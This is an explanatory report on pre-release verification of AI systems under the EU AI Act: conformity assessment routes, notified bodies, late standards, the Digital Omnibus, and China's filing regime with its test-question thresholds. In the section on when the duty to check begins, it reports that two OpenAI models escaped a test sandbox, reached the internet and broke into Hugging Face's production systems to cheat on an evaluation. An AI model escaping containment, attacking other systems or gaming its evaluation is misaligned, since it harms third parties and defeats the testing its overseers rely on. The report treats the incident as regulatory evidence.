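# Verifying AI systems before release: what a full regime requires and what can be done in the meantime

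## What it means to verify an AI system before release

Ex-ante verification of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means checking that it meets set requirements before anyone may sell or use it. Under ex-post control, authorities or courts act on a product that is already in use, often after it has hurt someone. Governments have applied ex-ante checks to lifts, medicines, aircraft and medical devices for decades, but the practice is new for AI. The European Union has taken it furthest in law with its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Under the act, AI systems classed as "high-risk" must pass a formal assessment before they enter the European market, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*.

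### Control before and after the sale

Lifts are a good first example because the rules for them are strict and easy to picture. The European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) provides for a final inspection before an installer places a new lift on the market. The installer chooses a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has appointed to assess products under a given law, and gives it documents including the plan of the complete lift. The body then checks the lift against the health and safety requirements in the directive's first annex.

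If the lift passes, the body issues a certificate that mentions the examinations and tests it carried out, and the body's identification number goes next to the CE marking in the lift car. The installer writes a declaration of conformity and keeps both documents for ten years in case the national authorities ask for them. If the lift fails, the body refuses the certificate. Under the European Union's lift rules, an installer who wants to try again must return to the same body, which prevents installers from looking for a more lenient one.

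All of that happens ex ante. The same directive also provides for recall, an ex-post measure, which for a lift means taking it apart and disposing of it safely after it has been installed. Authorities also look for faulty goods on sale. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) describes a sweep in which national authorities checked nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products and found that more than four in ten lacked required safety information. The products were already on sale, and the sweep checked what their listings disclosed, which is much easier than checking whether a cot is safe.

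An ex-ante check takes time and money from every producer, including those whose products are fine, and it catches only the faults that the requirements cover. Ex-post control leaves harmless products alone, but it can't begin until somebody notices the harm, which can be difficult with AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page points out that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so a rejected job applicant may struggle to tell whether the system treated them unfairly. A lift that drops gets reported the same day, but a program that sorts CVs and marks down one group of applicants by a few points could run for years without a complaint. The difficulty of noticing such harm is probably the best reason for checking these systems in advance.

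Regulators often have less time and fewer resources than their task demands, as Fry (2025) notes in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, so they concentrate on the products that could do the most damage instead of checking every one. The AI Act does this by banning a few practices outright and requiring an assessment before release only for high-risk AI systems. These include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates borrowers, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots.

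### Four strengths of control

Conformity assessment is the general name for the procedure that shows whether a product, system or organisation fulfils specified requirements. The term does not specify who carries out the procedure, although a great deal depends on it. Ex-ante control, meaning control before release, comes in roughly four strengths, which differ in who decides and who can stop a release.

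A declaration by the provider is the weakest form of verification. The provider, which is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, records its own judgment that the system is acceptable, without needing outside approval. Under the AI Act, for example, a provider whose system has a listed sensitive use, such as recruitment, may conclude that the system poses no significant risk because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The system is then not classed as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act in July 2026 and simplified the registration of such systems. The provider must still document its reasoning before release, and national authorities can ask to see it, but the provider can release the system without waiting for them.

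Under internal control, the provider also assesses its own system, but the law sets the requirements and the procedure. Again, no outsider can refuse approval in advance, but an authority can later compare the provider's file with the requirements, point by point, and show that the provider got something wrong. The AI Act (European Union, 2024) prescribes internal control for seven of the eight listed areas of high-risk use, including education, employment and law enforcement. For most of the listed uses, therefore, the assessment that the act requires involves no outside inspector.

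In a third-party assessment, a body independent of the provider, called a notified body, examines the system and can withhold the certificate. Among the uses listed in the AI Act, this applies only to biometrics, such as systems that identify people at a distance by their faces. A provider of such a system may choose internal control instead if it has fully applied the relevant technical standards. If it has not, or if the standards do not exist, it must go to a notified body. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system, which covers how the company organises design, testing and monitoring, and the technical documentation, which describes the system's design, data, tests and risk controls. The provider may choose any notified body and becomes its client. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, report that legal scholars have criticised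 the act for leaving assessments to private firms under contract to the providers they assess.

Under a licensing system, a product such as a new medicine cannot be sold until a public authority approves it. The AI Act has no general licensing requirement, but it comes close in two cases. The first is biometric systems that need outside assessment and are intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities. The market surveillance authority, a public body, assesses these instead of a notified body. The second comes from the Digital Omnibus, which makes the European Commission responsible for assessing, before release, systems that need third-party assessment and fall under its AI Office. These are mainly systems from companies that also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. In both cases, the authority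 only checks whether the system meets set requirements, while a medicines authority has wider discretion because it also weighs a drug's benefits against its risks.

This ranking reflects who can block a release, not how thorough the checks are. A provider with good engineers and full access to its own model may find more in an internal check than an outside body finds in a file. But the provider also has the strongest interest in a pass, and under the two weaker forms nobody else can block the release.

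### The chain behind European product law

The AI Act's drafters took this approach from the law on ordinary goods, where it dates back to 1985. That year, the European institutions agreed that the law would define only the essential requirements and technical standards would supply the detail, according to *European standardisation policy* by KAN, a German commission that deals with workplace safety standards. The New Legislative Framework, a 2008 package, modernised the arrangement, and most product laws now follow its template.

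The chain starts with the essential requirements, which specify a result and leave the technical means open. For high-risk AI, they address problems such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attacks and lack of transparency. European standards bodies then write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a manufacturer who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities take the product to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Manufacturers may choose another technical solution as long as it satisfies the law, according to the European Commission's *Lifts* page. They then have to show that it does, and most would rather have the presumption. Most of these standards for AI are still in preparation, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025),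 a timeline last updated in October 2026.

Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that tests and monitors the mostly private firms doing inspection and certification. By accrediting a firm, this body officially attests that the firm is competent and impartial. Accreditation is the preferred way for a firm to prove its competence before the state appoints it as a notified body. The 2008 package has eight assessment modules, lettered A to H. They range from module A, in which the manufacturer does everything alone, to module H, in which a notified body audits the manufacturer's whole quality system. Legislators choose from these modules for each type of product. The AI Act's notified-body procedure largely copies H1, a variant of module H.

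The manufacturer then affixes the CE marking, which is its own declaration that the product conforms, though many shoppers take it for an authority's approval. On a lift, the number beside the mark shows that an outsider took part. Market surveillance follows, in which public authorities check products on the market and can have them corrected or withdrawn. The declaration and the technical file make this work easier by giving officials something definite to compare with the product.

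For AI inside a product that already has its own safety law, such as a toy or a medical device, the AI Act adds its requirements to the product's existing assessment instead of creating a separate procedure. The Commission had wanted from the start to spare manufacturers two parallel checks. As a result, the form of the check depends on rules that legislators wrote with other dangers in mind. Jacobs and colleagues found that several of the modules open to such products include no mandatory audit of the quality management system, which is central to the act's own procedures.

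The links also depend on one another. If no harmonised standard exists, the biometrics provider cannot use internal control and needs a notified body. That body must be designated under the AI Act and may assess only the types of system its designation covers. Delays in writing standards therefore increase demand for assessors, who may also be delayed. The Commission also plans to change the framework by revising its rules on standards, product legislation and market surveillance together, in what the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) calls the "European product act".

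### The parts of a full regime

Taken apart, a full regime of ex-ante verification has eight components:

- a defined scope
- testable requirements
- competent assessors
- an examination procedure
- the power to refuse
- rules for changes
- funding
- a legal mandate

The regime's scope determines whether a provider has to apply at all. A requirement is testable if two competent assessors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. For example, the requirement that an elevator car must not fall if a rope breaks is testable. The AI Act's requirement for an appropriate level of accuracy becomes testable only once someone specifies the measure, the test data and the threshold, which is the purpose of the standards.

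Assessors need expertise in the technology they assess. An expert on pressure vessels may know nothing about machine learning, so the Digital Omnibus introduces a list of codes that ties each notified body's designation to particular products, biometric uses and underlying AI techniques. The examination procedure sets out what evidence the provider supplies and what the assessor does with it. The assessor's power to refuse approval makes the examination a form of control rather than advice.

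Rules for changes matter far more for AI than for lifts, because a lift changes slowly, through wear, whereas a provider can update software overnight. The AI Act's definition of an AI system also covers systems that adapt after deployment. Under the act, a change large enough to count as a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and certification, notes that changes the provider determined and documented in advance do not count.

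Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully placed one unit of a system on the market before the high-risk rules apply can keep selling units of the same type without certification until it significantly changes the design. Many older systems may therefore not be formally assessed until their providers make such a change, and some providers will have a reason to put off improvements.

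Funding is easy to overlook in a legal text. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the AI Office adequate staff and money, but only in a recital, the explanatory part of a law. This creates no posts and leaves the EU's budget procedure unchanged. An assessor also needs a legal mandate to demand documents and hold up a release against the provider's will. Without one, access depends on the company's consent, which it can withdraw when the findings become inconvenient. Researchers can develop tests and train assessors before a law grants this mandate, but assessors cannot refuse a release until then.

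As of December 2026, the AI Act provides for most of these components on paper, and it has applied generally since 2 August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were late. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those dates, no provider has to put a high-risk system through the act's conformity assessment.

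## Deciding which systems to check and against what

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, so the definition of "high-risk" determines how much of the market a pre-release check can cover. Legislators can select systems by what people use them for, by the product they are part of, or by how capable the underlying model is. The EU uses all three criteria, but it does not require a conformity assessment on the basis of capability alone.

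### Selecting by use, product or capability

Annex III of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the AI Act's original text, selects systems by their use. It lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Under employment, for example, it lists software that filters job applications but not software that only books the interviews.

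This method suits harms such as discrimination, which don't depend on a model's size. A model small enough to run on an office laptop can reject applicants unfairly. The drawbacks are that legislators have to foresee the use and that the provider gets to state what its system is for. A general-purpose chatbot can sort CVs even if its maker never sold it for that. Under the act, a company that repurposes the chatbot for recruitment becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties. The European Union's Digital Omnibus obliges the chatbot's maker to help that company with technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But the maker is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence to that effect in the terms of use may therefore leave the new provider with very little to show an assessor.

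Legislators can regulate a system regardless of its stated purpose. The Omnibus added a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers any system that lacks adequate safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", whatever the provider intended. The same test would be hard to apply to Annex III, because a general chatbot can foreseeably do a little of almost everything on the list.

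Annex I selects systems by product, using a list of EU product laws divided into two sections. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the AI Act's requirements apply directly. For those in Section B, which includes vehicles and aircraft, the requirements take effect only once the EU has written them into the sector's own rules. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and the Commission must now add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also specify, by August 2027, where Section A products can skip some of the AI Act's requirements because the law covering those products protects people equally well.

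In either section, the AI has to be the product itself or a "safety component" of it. The Omnibus narrowed that term. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for convenience, user assistance, performance or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, for example, the definition covers software that stops the doors closing on a passenger, but presumably not software that shortens the wait.

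Selection by capability can happen before anyone has decided what a model will be used for. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Pre-release reviews in the United States select by capability too. Training compute is a useful criterion because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas a model's uses may take years to emerge.

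Compute is still only a proxy for capability. Developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute, so a model under the threshold today may be more capable than one that was over it two years ago. In the EU, developers of models over the threshold must evaluate them and reduce their risks, but the models don't need a conformity assessment before release. Developers also have less technical detail to work from. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. Companies are directed to a code of practice instead, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

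A regime needs both a compute threshold and a list of uses if it is meant to cover small CV-sorting programs as well as models that are dangerous because of what they can do for anyone who asks. Such programs will never reach the threshold, and a list of uses will leave out such models.

### Two ways out of the high-risk class

The first exception is Article 6(3), which exempts listed systems whose provider sees no significant risk. It gives four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepares for an assessment listed in Annex III. Software that sorts incoming documents into folders clearly qualifies. The preparatory ground is more doubtful, because a recruiter with 400 applications may read only the software's summaries.

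The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as someone's performance at work, so most software that scores or ranks people should not qualify. But the provider decides whether its own system is exempt, and it saves money by deciding that it is. The original act required the provider to publish a short summary of its reasons in an EU database. The Omnibus removed the summary, so the public can still see which ground a provider relies on but no longer why the provider thinks it applies.

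The second way out is a flaw in the product route, which Jacobs and colleagues describe. An AI safety component counts as high-risk only if the host product already has to undergo third-party assessment under its own law, however much depends on the component. Product laws mostly set risk classes by hazards such as sharp edges, pressure and toxic materials, so adding a learning system can make a formerly harmless product dangerous without changing its class. Recital 64 of the act acknowledges that AI may bring risks into machinery and medical devices that the laws on those products do not address.

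Custom-made medical devices are the most worrying example. European law normally requires an outside assessment for the riskier classes of device, but it exempts most custom-made ones, with the main exception being the highest-risk implants. Jacobs and colleagues point to custom software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment where a mistake could kill the patient. This software belongs to the highest risk class for devices, but no outside body has to assess it because it is custom-made and not implanted. An AI safety component in it therefore falls outside the act's high-risk class, so the act's requirements on data, oversight and accuracy don't apply to it. The act has no fallback provision for such cases.

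Some sector laws partly make up for this. The EU's machinery rules require outside assessment of safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning, which automatically makes those functions high-risk under the AI Act. They remain high-risk after machinery's move to Section B, but the detailed requirements will come from the machinery rules. Most other product laws have no such clause.

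A related dispute concerns toys, some machines and some boats, whose makers can avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. Read literally, the act would not class AI in these products as high-risk, because the assessment is avoidable. Jacobs and colleagues argue that it does, because the act lets makers of products with high-risk AI avoid the assessment only if they also follow standards covering the AI requirements. That condition would be pointless if such products were never high-risk. The Omnibus seems to confirm their view, since it refers to high-risk systems in products whose makers have this choice. The Omnibus did not close the gap for custom-made devices.

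### When the duty to check begins

A regime also needs a trigger, the moment by which a provider must have passed the check. The AI Act's triggers are placing a system on the market (first making it available in the EU) and putting it into service (its first use there for its intended purpose). Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. The reason given in recital 25, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, is that the law should support innovation and respect freedom of science. The exemption is also practical, because developers test unfinished systems constantly and a formal assessment before each test would halt their work.

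The exemption is based on the assumption that a system under test can't hurt anyone outside the laboratory. That assumption failed in July 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had escaped a secure test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They did it to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. According to Stan, this was the first documented case of an AI agent leaving its test environment and attacking another company's production systems.

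A perfect pre-release check would not have prevented the break-in, because the harm came from the testing itself. If either model had been on the EU market, OpenAI would have had to assess and reduce that model's risks, but the act did not require anyone to approve the test. A few days later, on 2 August, the EU's AI Office gained the power to demand documents from developers of frontier models, run its own evaluations and request access. It can fine developers up to 3% of global turnover. These powers let it investigate a developer, but they do not require a check before a dangerous experiment.

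How far the act applies inside a company is debatable. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that it already applies once a developer deploys a system internally, for example by giving it to its own staff for everyday work. This reading is plausible because putting a system into service includes a provider's own use, and it would matter for companies that keep their strongest models in-house. Even then, the act would not cover tests done before internal deployment.

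The act does require an authority's approval for one kind of test, in which a provider tries out a high-risk system in real-world conditions, with real people and outside a laboratory. The provider must also have a testing plan. The Omnibus extended this scheme from the listed uses to AI in Section A products, and it lets member states set up similar schemes for Section B. The scheme would not have covered OpenAI's test, which was supposed to stay in a closed environment.

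Legislators could require the check earlier for the most capable models, at the start of a large training run, the first internal deployment or the first test in which a model acts on its own. Assessors would then have to do more checks, on systems that are still changing, and judge how well the test is contained as well as the model. This would be excessive for CV-sorting software, which can't reject any applicants until someone uses it. But a model that can break into other companies' systems could do so before release, so checking it only at release is too late.

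### What the system has to satisfy

Articles 9 to 15 of the European Union's AI Act contain the requirements for a high-risk system:

- Article 9, risk management: identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout the system's life, until those that remain are acceptable.
- Article 10, data: use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
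- Article 11, technical documentation: prepare a file that shows how the system meets the requirements. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.
- Article 12, record-keeping: build the system so that it logs events automatically.
- Article 13, transparency: give deployers instructions that explain what the system can and cannot do.
- Article 14, human oversight: design the system so that the people in charge can understand it, step in and override it.
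- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: reach an appropriate level of each and keep it up over time.

Article 17 also requires the company to run a quality management system. Most of these requirements can't be tested as written because they use terms with no fixed meaning, such as "sufficiently representative", "acceptable" and "appropriate".

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to turn such phrases into specific checks. They sorted the act's obligations into 11 requirements, split these into 48 smaller ones and attached 66 verification activities. They recorded whether each activity examines the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product, and whether it is a "control", such as confirming that a procedure or document exists, or a "test", which measures how the system behaves.

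Going by their tables, 13 of the 66 activities are tests and 53 are controls. An assessor who followed the mapping would spend much of the time checking that logs, policies and responsibilities are in place. These checks are useful, because investigators need logs to reconstruct a failure, but a company can pass nearly all of them with a system that performs badly.

### Turning "accuracy" into a measurement

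The mapping places Article 15's phrase "an appropriate level of accuracy" under technical robustness, narrows it to "accuracy and uncertainty", and assigns it one test, model calibration. This test compares a system's stated confidence with how often it is right.

The Swedish truck maker Scania supplied the team's case study, an AI system that watches the internal network of a vehicle for signs of a cyberattack. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a system marks 200 events as 90% likely to be attacks and 150 of them are. That is 75%, so the system is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Suppose it also marks 800 events as 60% likely to be attacks and 464 of them are, which is 58%, a gap of 2 points. A common summary measure, the expected calibration error, weights each gap by its share of the events:

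(200/1,000 × 15) + (800/1,000 × 2) = 4.6 percentage points

If the limit were 5 points, the system would pass, even though it is badly overconfident about the alarms an engineer is most likely to believe. An assessor who set a separate limit for each confidence level would fail it. So even when everyone agrees to test calibration, the verdict depends on the formula, the limit and the events in the test set.

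Calibration also covers only part of what people mean by accuracy. If one message in a thousand is an attack, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time but catches no attacks. So someone also has to set a minimum detection rate and a maximum number of false alarms. For Scania's technical file, Buscemi and colleagues list the detection rate, the delay under heavy traffic, robustness to noise and calibration curves, but they give no pass marks. Under Article 15, the provider must state its accuracy measures and results in the instructions for use, but without a standard it chooses the measures itself.

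To test whether data are representative, an assessor must also choose what they should represent. For recruitment software, this could be the people who apply for the job, the people qualified for it or the whole working population, and a dataset can match one of these groups but not another. In the Scania case, the team treated fairness in the data as balancing the types of attack, and it recorded that rare timing attacks had little coverage. That approach makes sense for a truck but would not help an assessor of recruitment software.

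In the Scania case, the team classed the system as high-risk, partly because it is a safety component. But vehicles belong to Section B, so on the product route the act's requirements would apply to the system only through vehicle law. Buscemi and colleagues present their mapping as a reusable reference and expect others to break the requirements down differently. The mapping cannot determine what counts as a pass, which the EU's approach leaves to standards.

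### Standards that came late

The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the act's final text appeared. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, they missed the first deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request to fit the final law and moved the deadline to August, and they missed that deadline too.

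In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, according to a summary of their announcement on the online reference site Longterm Wiki. The measures would allow a draft to go straight to publication after a favourable vote at the public enquiry stage, when outsiders can comment. The new target was the last quarter of 2026.

EN 18286, which describes a quality management system for AI providers, is the only standard so far to be cited in the Official Journal. Sources date its publication differently because it passed through several stages. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). They published the text in July. The citation followed in October, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that the standard became applicable on 14 October through a Commission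 implementing decision. The October date is the one with legal weight, because the presumption of conformity starts with the citation.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates the standard's effect when it says "This standard changes everything." EN 18286 supports Article 17, the duty to run a quality management system, and covers areas including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. A company can follow it fully and still not know how accurate its product has to be. The standard also does little for manufacturers who want to avoid an outside assessment by following standards, because they need standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

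Those standards are still in draft. The one on risk management has the working number prEN 18228. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) is a preview of the draft on record-keeping, which specifies the events a system should log, including those that may point to a substantial modification, and has separate rules for remote biometric identification. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) shows that the cybersecurity standard was also still a draft in the middle of the year. The Omnibus now requires the Commission to request further standards that let a manufacturer satisfy the AI Act and the law covering its product together. These are supposed to build on the unfinished AI standards.

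Little time remains to finish the standards. EN 18286 entered public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, and was cited almost a year later. At that pace, a draft would have to enter public enquiry by about mid-December 2026 to be cited before the rules for listed uses apply on 2 December 2027, and providers would then have no time to redesign anything. Some drafts are probably far enough along, but the full set seems unlikely to be cited early enough to give providers a comfortable margin.

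The standards process has drawn complaints about openness as well as speed. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies do this work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Consumer representatives took part in writing EN 18286, but the request still makes sense given what the committees are deciding. Unlike the safety margin for a lift cable, which is largely an engineering question, the number of qualified applicants a program may wrongly reject before its accuracy stops being "appropriate" is a question of fairness, and most of the people affected will never hear that a committee decided it.

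### If the standards do not arrive

As a fallback, Article 41 of the act lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", as implementing acts. It can do so only if the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline, or delivered something that departs from the request or neglects fundamental rights. It must also be the case that no suitable standard is cited in the Official Journal or expected to be within a reasonable period.

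A provider that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A provider that doesn't follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, which makes the specifications more binding than a standard. Once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, the Commission must repeal the overlapping specifications.

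The missed August 2025 deadline appears to satisfy the first condition. The second is harder to establish while CEN and CENELEC keep promising delivery, because the act doesn't define a "reasonable period". When legislators postponed the high-risk rules, they listed common specifications among the late items.

The Commission would have to find engineers to write common specifications, and companies might invest in meeting specifications that it later repeals. It would also face the same measurement problems, because it would still have to choose formulas, limits and test data. But it could set priorities, starting with accuracy and data quality for a few common uses such as recruitment, and it would answer publicly for the numbers it chose. If the drafts on those subjects are still unfinished in early 2027, the case for using Article 41 will be strong, since the alternatives are another postponement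 or assessments in which each provider sets its own pass mark.

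## Choosing and building the bodies that check

Once standards are finished, outside checks still require someone outside the company who can apply them. A government can appoint private firms to do this, as the EU does for most products, or it can examine systems itself, as China does and as the United States began to do in 2026. The choice affects who pays, who can see the criteria and what pressures the examiner faces.

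### How a private firm becomes a notified body

The AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one notifying authority, a public body that assesses, appoints and monitors the firms that carry out third-party assessments. A country can leave the assessing and monitoring to its national accreditation body. The notifying authority may not sell assessments or consultancy, and the officials who decide on an application must not be the ones who examined the applicant.

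A firm applies in the country where it is established, listing the types of AI system it wants to assess and normally attaching an accreditation certificate. The preferred standard for accreditation is EN ISO/IEC 17065, which covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. A firm that follows it must look for and deal with threats to its own impartiality, and whoever evaluated a product can't also decide whether to certify it. A firm without accreditation can send other evidence of its competence, but the next stage then takes longer.

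If the firm meets the requirements, the authority notifies the Commission and the other EU countries. They have two weeks to object when the notification includes an accreditation certificate and two months when it relies on other evidence. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the country and the firm, then decides whether the appointment is justified. Otherwise, the firm can start work as a notified body.

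The Commission then gives the body an identification number and lists it in NANDO, the EU's public database of notified bodies. Article 35 of the act, reproduced in DATUREX's *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies*, requires the Commission to keep the list up to date and to show which activities each body may carry out. Under the EU's Digital Omnibus, the codes for AI technologies can be combined with those for products and biometric uses, so an appointment can show that a firm knows both medical devices and the kind of AI inside them.

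### Accreditation is only one of the steps

Accreditation is easy to confuse with notification, as in the case of DEKRA, a large German testing company. DEKRA (2026) announced in March that the Dutch Accreditation Council had made it the first certification body accredited for biometric AI systems under the act. The accreditation covers systems that identify people at a distance, infer emotions, or sort people into categories by their physical or behavioural traits.

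DEKRA described itself as "now authorized to conduct conformity assessment" on these systems, which is an overstatement if it has only been accredited. The Dutch council attested that DEKRA is competent, but only a body that a notifying authority has designated under the AI Act can carry out the act's third-party assessments. DEKRA's announcement does not mention a designation. A provider that needs a certificate should therefore look up its assessor in NANDO and check the codes next to the name. Counting accredited firms would overstate how many can issue certificates.

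DEKRA also urged manufacturers to get certified before the August 2026 deadline. Four months later, the Omnibus moved that deadline to December 2027. An assessment firm that hired experts and paid for accreditation on the original schedule must now wait another 16 months before any provider is required to use it. Postponements give late firms more time but penalize early ones, which is a problem for a regime short of assessors.

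Many countries weren't ready to appoint bodies to do the checking. They had until 2 August 2025 to name both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. By 17 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine had named both, twelve had taken partial steps, such as naming one authority or drafting a bill that was still pending, and six had named neither. Firms in those six countries had nowhere to send their applications.

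### The assessors' warning about the timetable

The loudest complaints have come from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices. In October 2025 it warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" AI regulation, Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup*. Team-NB repeated the warning after legislators agreed to postpone the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

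Team-NB argues that the extra year doesn't make up for the almost two years that legislators let pass without setting up national designation procedures. Those procedures can begin only after the EU and its member states have adopted implementing rules, which Team-NB expects in early 2027 if everyone moves quickly. That would leave about a year and a half for authorities to designate the bodies and for the bodies then to assess every AI medical device that needs a certificate. Late standards slow the assessments, because an assessor without a standard has to judge each manufacturer's own solution. Team-NB expects bottlenecks towards the deadline and, if policy doesn't change, "a failed implementation" for medical devices.

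Team-NB has an interest here, since its members want designation to be easier. But the sequence it describes follows from the law, and its estimate of early 2027 already assumes that governments act quickly.

The Omnibus eases the process somewhat by letting a firm make a single application for designation under the AI Act and under a product law, if the product law offers such a procedure. The firm can reuse documents from its existing designations. One designation under the AI Act then covers all the Section A product laws for which the firm is designated, so a firm designated for both toys and lifts needs to apply only once.

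As a stopgap, bodies already notified under a Section A product law may assess the AI requirements as part of their normal work, provided an authority has checked their independence, integrity and in-house competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus is unclear about what happens after that date. Under its recital, the stopgap lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for AI in products apply. The article sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. If the recital prevails, a body still waiting for its designation in February 2028 would have to stop assessing when manufacturers most needed it. The Commission could settle this with a sentence of guidance, ideally well before 2028.

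### When the provider pays its assessor

Companies pay the notified bodies that assess them and can take their next product elsewhere, so a body that fails too many systems may lose clients. Even if nobody takes a bribe, an assessor may accept a thin test report because asking for a better one would annoy a good customer.

The best evidence on the problem comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. Under this system, auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements.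 These auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the assignment, the payment or the repeat measurements mattered most. Gujarat's auditors also worked under weaker supervision than European notified bodies do. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that professional pride is enough to keep auditors honest.

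The AI Act contains a fair number of safeguards for notified bodies, which assess AI systems under the act. DATUREX's *Recital 126*, which reproduces the act's explanatory text, lists independence, competence and the absence of conflicts of interest among the conditions for notification. A notified body must be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help to design, market or use the systems they assess, and it may not sell consultancy that would compromise its judgment. It must tell other notified bodies when it refuses or withdraws an approval, which makes it harder for a provider to hide a failure and try again elsewhere. The notifying authority can suspend or withdraw a body's appointment, and the Commission can investigate if it doubts the body's competence.

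Most of these rules deal with ties that an authority can look up, such as ownership, consultancy contracts and second jobs. They do much less about an assessor's hope of repeat business, which leaves no record. Supervisors have to deal with that, and would need to repeat some assessments themselves, as the engineers in Gujarat did, because a file that a lenient assessor has approved may show no problems.

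The Omnibus includes a partial remedy for the systems whose assessment it assigns to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and it can immediately withdraw the work from a body that does it badly. The provider still pays the body directly but applies to the Commission, which assigns the assessor. The assessor therefore has less reason to please the provider and more reason to satisfy the Commission. Legislators could extend this arrangement to all notified bodies fairly cheaply, because it changes who assigns the assessor while the provider still pays.

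### China's filing system

In China, the state decides whether a service can be released, although the provider does most of the testing. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies and research institutes that develop such systems without offering them to the public. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", and in practice the authorities treat public chatbots as having both.

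The provider does the assessment itself or hires someone to do it. It then submits the report, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Provincial officials check the material and can test the service before they pass the file to the national office. A company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed goes through a simpler registration with the local office.

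Unlike the AI Act, the Chinese system has numerical pass marks. They come from a 2024 technical document called TC260-003, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over its approach in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider needs three sets of questions:

- At least 2,000 questions that test whether the service generates prohibited content. They must cover 31 listed risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and violations of privacy. The provider samples at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
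- At least 500 questions that the service should refuse to answer. In a sample of at least 300, it must refuse at least 95%.
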